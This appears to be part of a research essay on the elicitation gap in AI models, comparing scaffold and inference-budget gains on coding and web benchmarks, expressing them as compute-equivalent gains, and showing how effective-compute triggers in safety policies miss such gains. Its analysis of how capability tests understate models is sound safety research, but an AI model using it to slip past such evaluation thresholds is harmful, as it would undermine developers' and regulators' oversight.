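Developers now train models to do many things that scaffolds used to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes how planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors are moving into the weights this way. A model that already checks its own work gains little from a scaffold that tells it to, so outsiders should find less extra capability after release.

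### The debate about an overhang

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gabriel Alfour argued that AI is probably in an "overhang", meaning that existing models have capabilities that nobody has yet drawn out. He thinks people consistently underestimate the size of this overhang. In his view, tests overstate how safe a model is unless the evaluators are better at drawing out its capabilities than researchers will be in two, five or ten years.

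Critics replied that reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of the easily reached capabilities. The failures they saw looked like poor reasoning, which scaffolds can do little to fix. They also pointed out that METR's scaffolding work had achieved less than OpenAI's further training of the same models, as in the GPT-4 experiment described in the first section.

One critic asked for a useful task that current models could do with better elicitation. Alfour listed methods, such as better prompts and scaffolds, but didn't name a task. He argued that people will know much more about using today's models in three years, so failing to think of an example now is weak evidence against an overhang unless one has seriously tried. His argument is a good reason to expect some overhang, but it doesn't show how large it is. He also accepts that the overhang has shrunk in some respects because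 people have found the easiest improvements.

He did cite the coding products Cursor and Claude Code as evidence, saying they are much better at programming than the models alone, mainly because of their scaffolding.

### Scaffold gaps on SWE-bench

The 100-line scaffold from the first section, mini-SWE-agent, is a good test of that claim. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and notes that mini-SWE-agent's scores are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger, though the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

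Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) offers a closer comparison because one evaluator ran the same models in different scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of them with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop, and 85.8% with Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex. The commercial products did no better on this benchmark, but they cost a third to a half as much per task and finished about four times as fast. Mini-SWE-agent may have scored higher because it let the models work for longer.

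If training is replacing scaffolds, the choice of scaffold should also matter less for newer models. A survey by Guo and colleagues collected scores that allow a rough test. The last column of this table, which is not in the survey, gives the share of the weaker scaffold's failures that the better scaffold avoided.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points | Share of failures avoided |
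|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The gap shrinks a lot in percentage points. The survey reports a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for publicly available scaffolds with "Claude Opus 4/4.5", but the lower figure is for Opus 4 and the higher one is for Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5 alone, mini-SWE-agent and the much larger OpenHands score only 0.8 points apart. The table shows a wider gap because it includes Anthropic's scaffold.

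Much of the decline in the gap occurs because scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already solves 77% of the tasks can't gain another 25 points. As a share of the tasks a model fails, the gap falls much less, from between 20% and 30% for the two oldest models to 17% or 18% for the two newest.

Even that smaller decline is uncertain, because the scores come from different sources with different reasoning settings and retry rules. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended reasoning but 74.4% with medium reasoning in the same scaffold, a larger difference than the one between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The survey also lists six scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only two results for Opus 4, and trying more scaffolds tends to widen the range.

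Epoch AI, a research institute, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark and has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. No scaffold could raise that score by more than three points, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence of how much the newest models could still gain.

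The gap was once much larger. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds usually gave the model more tools or more inference compute. Many also had prompts written for the benchmark, with separate steps for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

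With its best public scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the 64.9% that the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored with mini-SWE-agent. The critics could fairly say that waiting for the next model achieved as much as the work on scaffolds. For safety, though, it matters that people could get nearly the same performance from weights that already existed.

### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and 14 models varied by at least 10 points. The next table gives four examples, with the last column again calculated from the scores.

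| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Share of failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 24% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 51% |

In these examples, the newer models gain at least as much from a better scaffold as GPT-5 does. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with their developers' own coding products, and other people got 18 to 21 points more out of them. GPT-5 scored lowest here with mini-SWE-agent, although that scaffold does very well on SWE-bench.

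These differences are too large to be mostly due to chance, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. Teams submit their own results, and they can tune a scaffold to the public tasks. Scaffolds also differ in how many tokens they use. With Claude Opus 4.6, the median attempt in Meta-Harness used 755,000 input tokens, more than nine times as many as in Terminus 2, where the model scored 62.9%.

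Running out of time may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex hit the time limit in 20.7% of its attempts with Terminus 2 and 8.1% with a scaffold called Mux, and it scored 9.9 points higher with Mux. But time doesn't seem to explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored nearly 12 points higher with Terminus-KIRA than with Terminus 2 despite hitting the limit equally often with both.

Web browsing shows a similar gap. On WebArena, where an agent completes tasks on copies of realistic websites, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% with the general-purpose BrowserGym and 71.6% with the more specialised OpAgent. Starace's GAIA experiment also did not find that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds.

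If the critics are right, gaps should be small on tasks like the ones developers train on and larger elsewhere. SWE-bench and WebArena fit this pattern. Terminal-Bench fits less well, because its tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning: they have automatic tests, and much of the work is programming.

### Fixed budgets and larger budgets

The two sides are partly talking about different gaps. One critic explicitly excluded enormous spending on inference as too inefficient to count, while the AI Security Institute's experiments measure what happens when the budget grows. In the notation of the first section, G is the sum of two parts:

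fixed-budget part = [highest P(w, s, T, b₀) over all available s and T] − P(w, s₀, T₀, b₀)

extra-budget part = [highest P(w, s, T, b) over all (s, T, b) in F(R, t)] − [highest P(w, s, T, b₀) over all available s and T]

The fixed-budget part of the gap is the gain from a better scaffold and better tools at the evaluator's token budget. The extra-budget part is the further gain when the actor uses more tokens than that.

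As models improve, the gain from a better scaffold at the same token budget can shrink while the gain from a larger budget grows. Suppose an older model scores 40% in the evaluation, 55% with the best scaffold at the same budget, and 58% with 20 times the tokens, while a newer model scores 70%, 74% and 90% under the same conditions. The gain from the scaffold falls from 15 points to 4, but the gain from the larger budget rises from 3 points to 16, so the total gap grows from 18 points to 20.

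These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to plan and correct itself makes an elaborate scaffold less necessary and also helps the model make good use of a long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gained more from large budgets is consistent with this.

SWE-bench Verified can show only the part of the gap that exists at a fixed budget. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of rereading per task, and has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. Raising the limits would therefore change scores little, and a narrow range of scores on this benchmark is not evidence about tasks that need much more work.

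The boundary between the two parts is hard to measure because cutting a long attempt off early may understate what an agent could do with a small budget. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this affects METR's curves of time horizon against cost, and gives the example of GPT-5, which he says leaves necessary steps until late in the attempt. If better elicitation raised a model's score at small budgets, the fixed-budget part would grow and the extra-budget part would shrink by the same amount.

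### How little of the search people have done

Elicitation covers much more than buying inference compute. Even with fixed weights, it includes prompts, scaffolds, activation steering (changing the signals inside a model while it runs) and methods that nobody has invented yet.

People rarely explore these possibilities for long with any one model, because developers replace their leading models every few months and it makes little sense to spend years on an old model when a better one is available. By contrast, thousands of researchers spent years studying ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018. If developers paused work on new models, researchers would put more effort into existing ones, and the gap for those models might grow faster than it does now.

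Elicitation may also become harder as models improve. People often elicit an ability by showing the model how a person would do the task, but Redwood Research notes that models might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. Demonstrations could then fail to bring out a model's best performance in the areas where it is most capable.

This argument shows that the gap could be large, but not that it is.

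### What cheaper tokens change

The gap can also grow simply because tokens get cheaper. More people can then afford a token budget that few could before, so F(R, t) expands even if nobody has more money or a better scaffold.

If the price falls by a factor of c, the same money buys c times as many tokens. On a capability curve that rises by g points per tenfold increase in tokens, the score then rises by

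g × log₁₀ c.

In McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath runs, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a curve kept that slope, halving the price of tokens would add 3.5 points on the same budget, because the budget would buy twice as many tokens. Cheaper tokens don't raise the score once a curve has levelled off.

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In Vals AI's results, the December 2025 version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 75.0% of SWE-bench Verified at $0.28 per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a version from mid-2026, solved 88.8% at about $0.01. Because the lower price is rounded to the nearest cent, the price per task could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 19 to 56. This comparison covers only two models on one flawed benchmark, so it is not a reliable estimate of the general trend.

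Such comparisons also overstate how fast the gap grows, because the cheaper result comes from a different model, while the elicitation gap depends on the price of running the same weights. That price falls when hardware gets cheaper, the software that runs the model gets more efficient, or providers accept lower profits, but not when somebody trains a better small model. The developer of a closed model can also keep the price high or withdraw the model, whereas anyone can run public weights on the cheapest hardware available.

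Nor does a lower price per token always make a completed task cheaper. The average cost of a solved task is

(price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate,

so a model that uses more tokens can cancel out a fall in their price. Vals AI's results for four versions of Google's Gemini Flash show this happening. The price per million tokens and the cost per solved task are calculated from its figures.

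| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Average price per million tokens | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.8% | 1.40 million | $0.68 | $1.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 2.53 million | $0.47 | $1.49 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.8% | 3.57 million | $0.40 | $1.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 5.92 million | $0.37 | $2.74 |

The average price per token fell by 45% from the first version to the last, but the cost per solved task more than doubled. The differences in score are small enough to be due to chance. The average price per token may have fallen without Google cutting its prices, because longer attempts involve more rereading, which providers charge less for.

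Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in benchmark scores. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts models' scores for the cost of running each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the best scores rose 48% faster than the cost-adjusted scores, and progress among models below a fixed cost had levelled off. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, a mathematics competition, scores grew at similar rates whatever the spending limit. The adjustment can't isolate the effect of inference compute, because expensive models are often larger or better trained.

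When inference gets cheaper, someone who keeps using the same model can run it for longer or more often. One of the AI Security Institute's hacking attempts cost $10. At a tenth of the price, the same $10 would pay for one attempt ten times as long, which might solve a harder task, or for ten attempts of the original length against different targets. Running ten attempts this way wouldn't change the model's score on each task, but it would let an attacker try ten times as many targets. Lower prices also let evaluators run longer tests, but the scores they have already published don't rise until someone tests the old model again.

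## Expressing the gains in units of training compute

Points are harder to gain on some benchmarks than on others, so a scaffold that adds 8 points on a programming test may differ a lot in importance from a tool that adds 8 points on a science exam. To compare such gains, researchers estimate how much more training compute would have been needed to raise the score by the same amount. Training compute is a natural unit because increasing it improves a model fairly predictably at a wide range of tasks.

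### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
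3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that the developer uses the training compute as efficiently as possible, with the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. Otherwise, part of the difference between C and C′ may reflect wasted compute.

The third step requires knowing how scores rise with training compute. Suppose they rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase, and a new scaffold adds 8 points. Then

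10 × log₁₀(C′/C) = 8, so C′/C = 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3.

The scaffold raised the score by the same amount as multiplying the training compute by 6.3 would have, without any further training. More generally, if a benchmark score rises by m points per tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds d points gives the same gain as multiplying training compute by 10^(d/m).

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) put the difference in training compute between successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, at a factor of about 100, not counting better algorithms. A 6.3-fold gain is worth about two-fifths of a generation on a logarithmic scale (100^0.4 ≈ 6.3).

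### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other people's papers, which they searched for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. One case involves few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with solved examples than the version with 175 billion weights did without them. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one had taken about 26 times as much compute. Since the smaller model scored higher, an unaided model would need even more compute than that to match it, so the estimate of 26 times is a lower bound.

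The table gives five of the estimates. The first three enhancements leave the weights alone, and the last two require fine-tuning.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | above 9 on several benchmarks | none | about 10 times higher |
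| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | above 10 on programming problems | none | about 80 times higher |
| Toolformer, a model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model taught to use a web browser | above 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |

LATS has a model try several lines of action, test the code it writes and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 with this scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold difference between them is an estimate. The gain also combines the effect of the scaffold's design with that of using 80 times the inference compute, the same difficulty as in Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiments.

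Where Davidson and colleagues had no suitable pair of models, they used the slope of the scores, as in the 6.3 example. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than the simple ReAct loop, equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because the slope rests on only two models.

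An enhancement's usual benefit may be smaller than a lower bound estimated on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair of models with the highest gain when a benchmark offered several pairs to compare. The inventors of an enhancement also have a reason to test it where it does well.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, but these numbers come from models from 2023 and earlier, which mostly lacked skills that current models learn in training. Asking a current model to think aloud would not improve it as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would.

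### Benchmark, model family and scale

The same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on factual questions, above 7 on general question answering, and about 1 (no benefit) on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The gain depends as much on how quickly benchmark scores rise with training compute as on how many points the enhancement adds. The 8-point scaffold's gain of 6.3 would be about 40 if scores rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and about 2.5 if they rose by 20.

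The estimate also depends on which family of models is used for the comparison. The chain-of-thought estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, so the comparison exaggerated the compute needed to match chain of thought. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic's models, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Those benchmarks involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

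Some enhancements, including chain of thought, help larger models more, which makes the definition of the gain ambiguous. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as moving the curve of capability against training compute to the left, so that a developer can reach the same level with less compute or a higher level with the same compute. These two ways of measuring the gain give the same result if the curve moves by the same factor everywhere, but may not if the factor varies with scale.

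Suppose instead that the scaffold adds 8 points to this model's score but less to those of smaller models, so that scores with the scaffold rise by 13 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Matching this model's new score without the scaffold still takes 6.3 times the training compute. But a developer who uses the scaffold to keep the old score can reduce training compute only by a factor of 10^(8/13), or about 4.1.

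### Combined gains and gains without a value

Two enhancements with gains of 6.3 each have a combined gain of about 40 only if the points they add sum in full. If each adds 8 points alone but they add 12 together, the combined gain is 10^1.2, or about 16. Davidson and colleagues expect such diminishing returns but found few papers that tested enhancements both separately and together.

Data exist for Minerva, a mathematics model that Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers. Adding majority voting raised the estimated gain, as a multiple of training compute, from 5 to 6 on school mathematics, from 5 to 12 on science questions, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that a straight line does not describe how these scores rise with compute.

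A very large gain can mean only that extra training does little on a particular benchmark. If scores rise by one point per tenfold increase in compute, a scaffold that adds 8 points has a gain of 100 million. If scores don't rise at all, no value of C′ exists and the gain is undefined. This can happen near a ceiling. For example, if models without a scaffold level off at 90%, no amount of training compute is equivalent to a scaffold that reaches 95%. METR (2026) describes a similar limit on another measure, the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which is finite only for agents that can reach that score.

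The gain is also undefined when a task needs something that training can't supply, such as the ability to run programs or the contents of a secret database. For agents, Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead of with the bare model, but they found little data for that comparison.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score with less training if the model uses more inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the terms of this exchange from experiments with language models and game-playing programs. They expected the following for models like GPT-4:

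| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | a factor of about 10 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | a factor of about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap verification and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

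The last row depends on a good verifier. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, generates many programs for each problem. If it may submit only ten of them, about 28 times as much inference compute can replace a factor of 10 in training compute, but adding more inference compute replaces no further training compute. If it may submit all of them, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a million times as much inference compute can replace a factor of 1,000. They have low confidence in that estimate because it extends the trend over twice the range of the data, and because even unlimited attempts stopped helping on a set of easier mathematics problems.

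These ratios compare the inference compute of two different models that reach the same score. Someone working with fixed weights has to increase inference compute by more than the ratio, partly because the smaller model started out using less compute per token. In one AlphaCode example, matching a model with ten times the training compute takes the smaller model about 30 times as much inference compute as the larger one uses, but 1,000 times as much as the smaller one used before.

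Even a very large increase in inference compute can be practical for a single task. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and generating one token with it takes about 3 × 10¹¹. Using a million times the usual compute on a 1,000-token answer would therefore take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the training compute. No company could do this for all its customers, but an evaluator or an attacker might do it for one important problem.

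Developers have a different incentive because they pay for everyone's inference as well as for training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* first assumes, for simplicity, that ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 10. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each and give its customers the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. If cutting training compute by a factor of 10 instead requires 10^α times as much inference compute, total compute is lowest when training's share is α/(1 + α). With α = 1.4, that share is 58%, so the two budgets stay similar even when the tradeoff isn't one for one.

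*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) does a similar optimisation for repeated sampling and concludes that a developer who expects to draw many samples should train on more text than is usually recommended for a model of that size. People who get the model later don't have to follow any of these plans, because the developer has already paid for the training.

### Where the exchange stops

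Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only up to a point. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that searching through more moves could replace training compute, but the scope for doing so shrank to nothing as the program approached perfect play. Combining methods that work in different ways extends how far inference compute can replace training compute, but methods that both call the model repeatedly, such as tree search and repeated sampling, probably interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to substitute for a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute on tasks whose solutions are not easy to check.

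A 2026 analysis for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for the same exchange in newer models. It reports that replacing a factor of 10 in training compute takes about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute. However, its example supports a ratio of only 14. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The two groups of models also differ in more than training compute, and the comparison counts tokens, each of which takes less compute in a smaller model.

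The exchange rate also varies between tasks. MIRI compared two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate would therefore overstate how much inference compute helps a small model on some hard tasks.

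The training-compute equivalent of a gain also depends on the kind of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. If he is right, a given increase in inference compute replaces a much larger increase in reinforcement learning compute than in compute for the initial training on text. Epoch AI considers the data behind this comparison limited.

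### Newer estimates for reasoning models

The main estimate since 2023 comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's models. It used the curve to estimate how much training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided the result by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold. Estimates for other reasoning models and for two mathematics benchmarks were mostly between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

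Only part of that tenfold gain is available with fixed weights. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training. The two contributed about equally, so each accounts for a factor of roughly 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. By this rough calculation, a tenfold increase in inference compute was worth a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 in training compute, compared to about 5 at the rate MIRI reports.

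The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. With the largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Epoch AI adds that a very large gain may correspond to a "purely fictional" training run, because there isn't enough text to train such a model.

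A high gain doesn't mean that reasoning reaches a score with the least compute either, because the measure doesn't subtract the compute the enhancement uses. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary models with models that had learned to reason by imitating another model. On general multiple-choice tasks, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights matched a reasoning model with 3 billion, with a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long. On open-ended tasks, they came closer to the ordinary models' efficiency.

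### Yearly growth and today's agents

Other estimates describe how fast enhancements improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that they add a factor of 3 each year, on top of progress in training. That would amount to a factor of 27 over three years, but the estimate includes methods that change the weights, and most of the enhancements used in such calculations date from only 2022 and 2023. Eli and Joel tried to project future gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but acknowledged that their work was incomplete and involved a lot of guesswork.

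*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could use the same unit to leave a safety buffer for later improvements, and argues that enhancements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute. The 2023 estimates mostly support this for a single enhancement. If a generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, even a 30-fold gain is only about three-quarters of a generation on a logarithmic scale. The estimates provide much less evidence about many enhancements together, or about tasks whose answers are easy to check, where Villalobos and Atkinson's highest estimate is equivalent to two generations.

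No estimate from 2025 or 2026 replaces the 2023 figures for today's agents. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues still cite the tenfold gain for LATS in their recent analysis of 18 models, but note that scaffolds have since become much more complex. They measure the effect of scaffolds by the price of inference rather than in training compute. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark cut the price of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On GAIA, however, the same switch improved results for some models and worsened them for others, so even one pair of scaffolds may not have a single gain that applies to all models.

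A price reduction can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how agents' scores rise with training compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI measured gains directly by training a small version of GPT-2 with and without various improvements to the training method, then calculating how much extra compute the model needed to predict text equally well without them. This approach would be harder for scaffolds, because models that are cheap enough to train for an experiment can barely do the tasks that people give to agents.

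## Why a limit on effective compute does not limit these gains

Some AI companies have used training compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Raw compute is a poor guide, because a developer with better training methods gets a more capable model from the same hardware. Their policies therefore refer to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, relative to a reference model:

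E(w) = C × a,

where C is the compute that went into the weights w, as a multiple of the reference model's, and a is the efficiency of the algorithms on the same scale. A model trained with three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

Nobody can measure *a* directly, so developers infer effective compute from performance. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of tracking how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The 2025 version defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pre-trained model equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. This measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain from the previous section but describes only the weights, so a better scaffold or a larger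 token budget leaves it unchanged.

### The rule and the premise that fails

Effective compute supports a simple rule. Let w be a model that the developer has already assessed, w′ a new model and k a fixed number such as 4. If

E(w′) / E(w) < k,

the old assessment still applies and the developer doesn't have to repeat it. A legal cap on effective compute relies on similar reasoning if lawmakers set it slightly above the models that have already passed their tests.

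The rule needs three premises:

1. Capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so a model with less than k times as much is only somewhat more capable when both run in the same system.
2. The old assessment left a margin at least that large below the level of concern.
3. The assessment came close to the best performance that anyone will get from the weights while the rule is in force.

Capability may not rise smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its analysis. Whether the margin is wide enough also depends on how good the tests are. But even if capability rises smoothly and the margin is wide enough, the rule fails because people can keep getting more capability out of the same weights.

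If the weights don't change, the ratio is exactly 1, so no value of k above 1, however low, triggers a new assessment. Yet P(w, s, T, b) can rise with every change to the scaffold, the tools or the budget. When OpenAI changed two memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled while its effective compute stayed the same.

Small scaffold improvements can also add up without requiring a retest. The rule accounts for small training gains because it compares each new model with the last one assessed, so two successive doublings of effective compute count as a factor of 4. Four successive scaffold improvements, each equivalent to 1.5 times the training compute, would together be equivalent to about 5 times if their gains multiply, but the effective compute ratio would still be 1.

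Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to stop a training run and test, because a developer can track it during training, before anyone has built a scaffold for the new model. A cap also limits how capable the weights themselves become, which matters because good tools don't make up for a weak model. But the cap doesn't measure how much capability people can add afterwards.

### A successor with a better scaffold

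Suppose a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a new assessment, and a developer trains a successor with twice the effective compute of the model it assessed. Meanwhile, somebody publishes the scaffold from the previous section's example. It adds 8 points on a benchmark where scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so it is equivalent to a 6.3-fold increase in training compute.

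The successor's extra effective compute adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 points. With the scaffold, the system scores 11 points higher than the one the developer assessed, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^1.1, or about 12.6 (2 × 6.3). A trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute is meant to catch any gain above 6 points, but this system has gained nearly twice that without reaching the trigger.

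The next table compares this case with others. The third column gives the part of the scaffold's gain that the old assessment didn't include.

| Change since the old assessment | Ratio of effective compute | Untested scaffold gain | Combined factor | New assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new scaffold | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | No |
| Successor, old scaffold | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Successor, new scaffold | 2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | No |
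| Successor, new scaffold, but the old test used one worth a factor of 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | No |
| Larger successor, old scaffold | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The larger successor needs a new assessment even though its combined factor is less than half that of the smaller successor with the new scaffold.

The factor of 12.6 is correct only if the two gains multiply, which means that the scaffold adds the same 8 points to the successor's score as it added to the original model's. It may add fewer, since the successor may already do some of what the scaffold is for. If it added only 6 points, the combined factor would be about 8. The factor would fall below 4 only if the scaffold added less than about 3 points. Some enhancements instead help stronger models more, and then the factor would be above 12.6.

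It also assumes that the old assessment was run without the scaffold. If the evaluators had used it, its 8 points would already be in the recorded score, and the successor's system would score only 2 points above it. A developer can reduce the problem by testing with the best scaffold available, but can't test with scaffolds that don't exist yet.

Finally, the factor of 6.3 comes from one benchmark and may be very different on the dangerous tasks that the assessment is about.

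### What developers' policies require

The first policies allowed for a model's abilities improving after training. In 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it to the dangerous level. That work included scaffolding, tool use and better prompts, but only the best techniques Anthropic knew at the time.

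As a safety buffer, Anthropic also aimed to design the policy's tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A scaffold worth a factor of 6.3 would use up that whole buffer. The buffer also had to cover training between tests. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one test and its effective compute had grown fourfold by the next, only a factor of 1.5 would remain.

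If a model already on sale turned out to be able to pass the tests for dangerous abilities, Anthropic planned to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawal unnecessary.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed the rule to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its latest evaluations under the old rule had finished three days late, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. It also admits that some of those evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But these methods were well known and easy to apply,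 so regular testing doesn't guarantee good elicitation.

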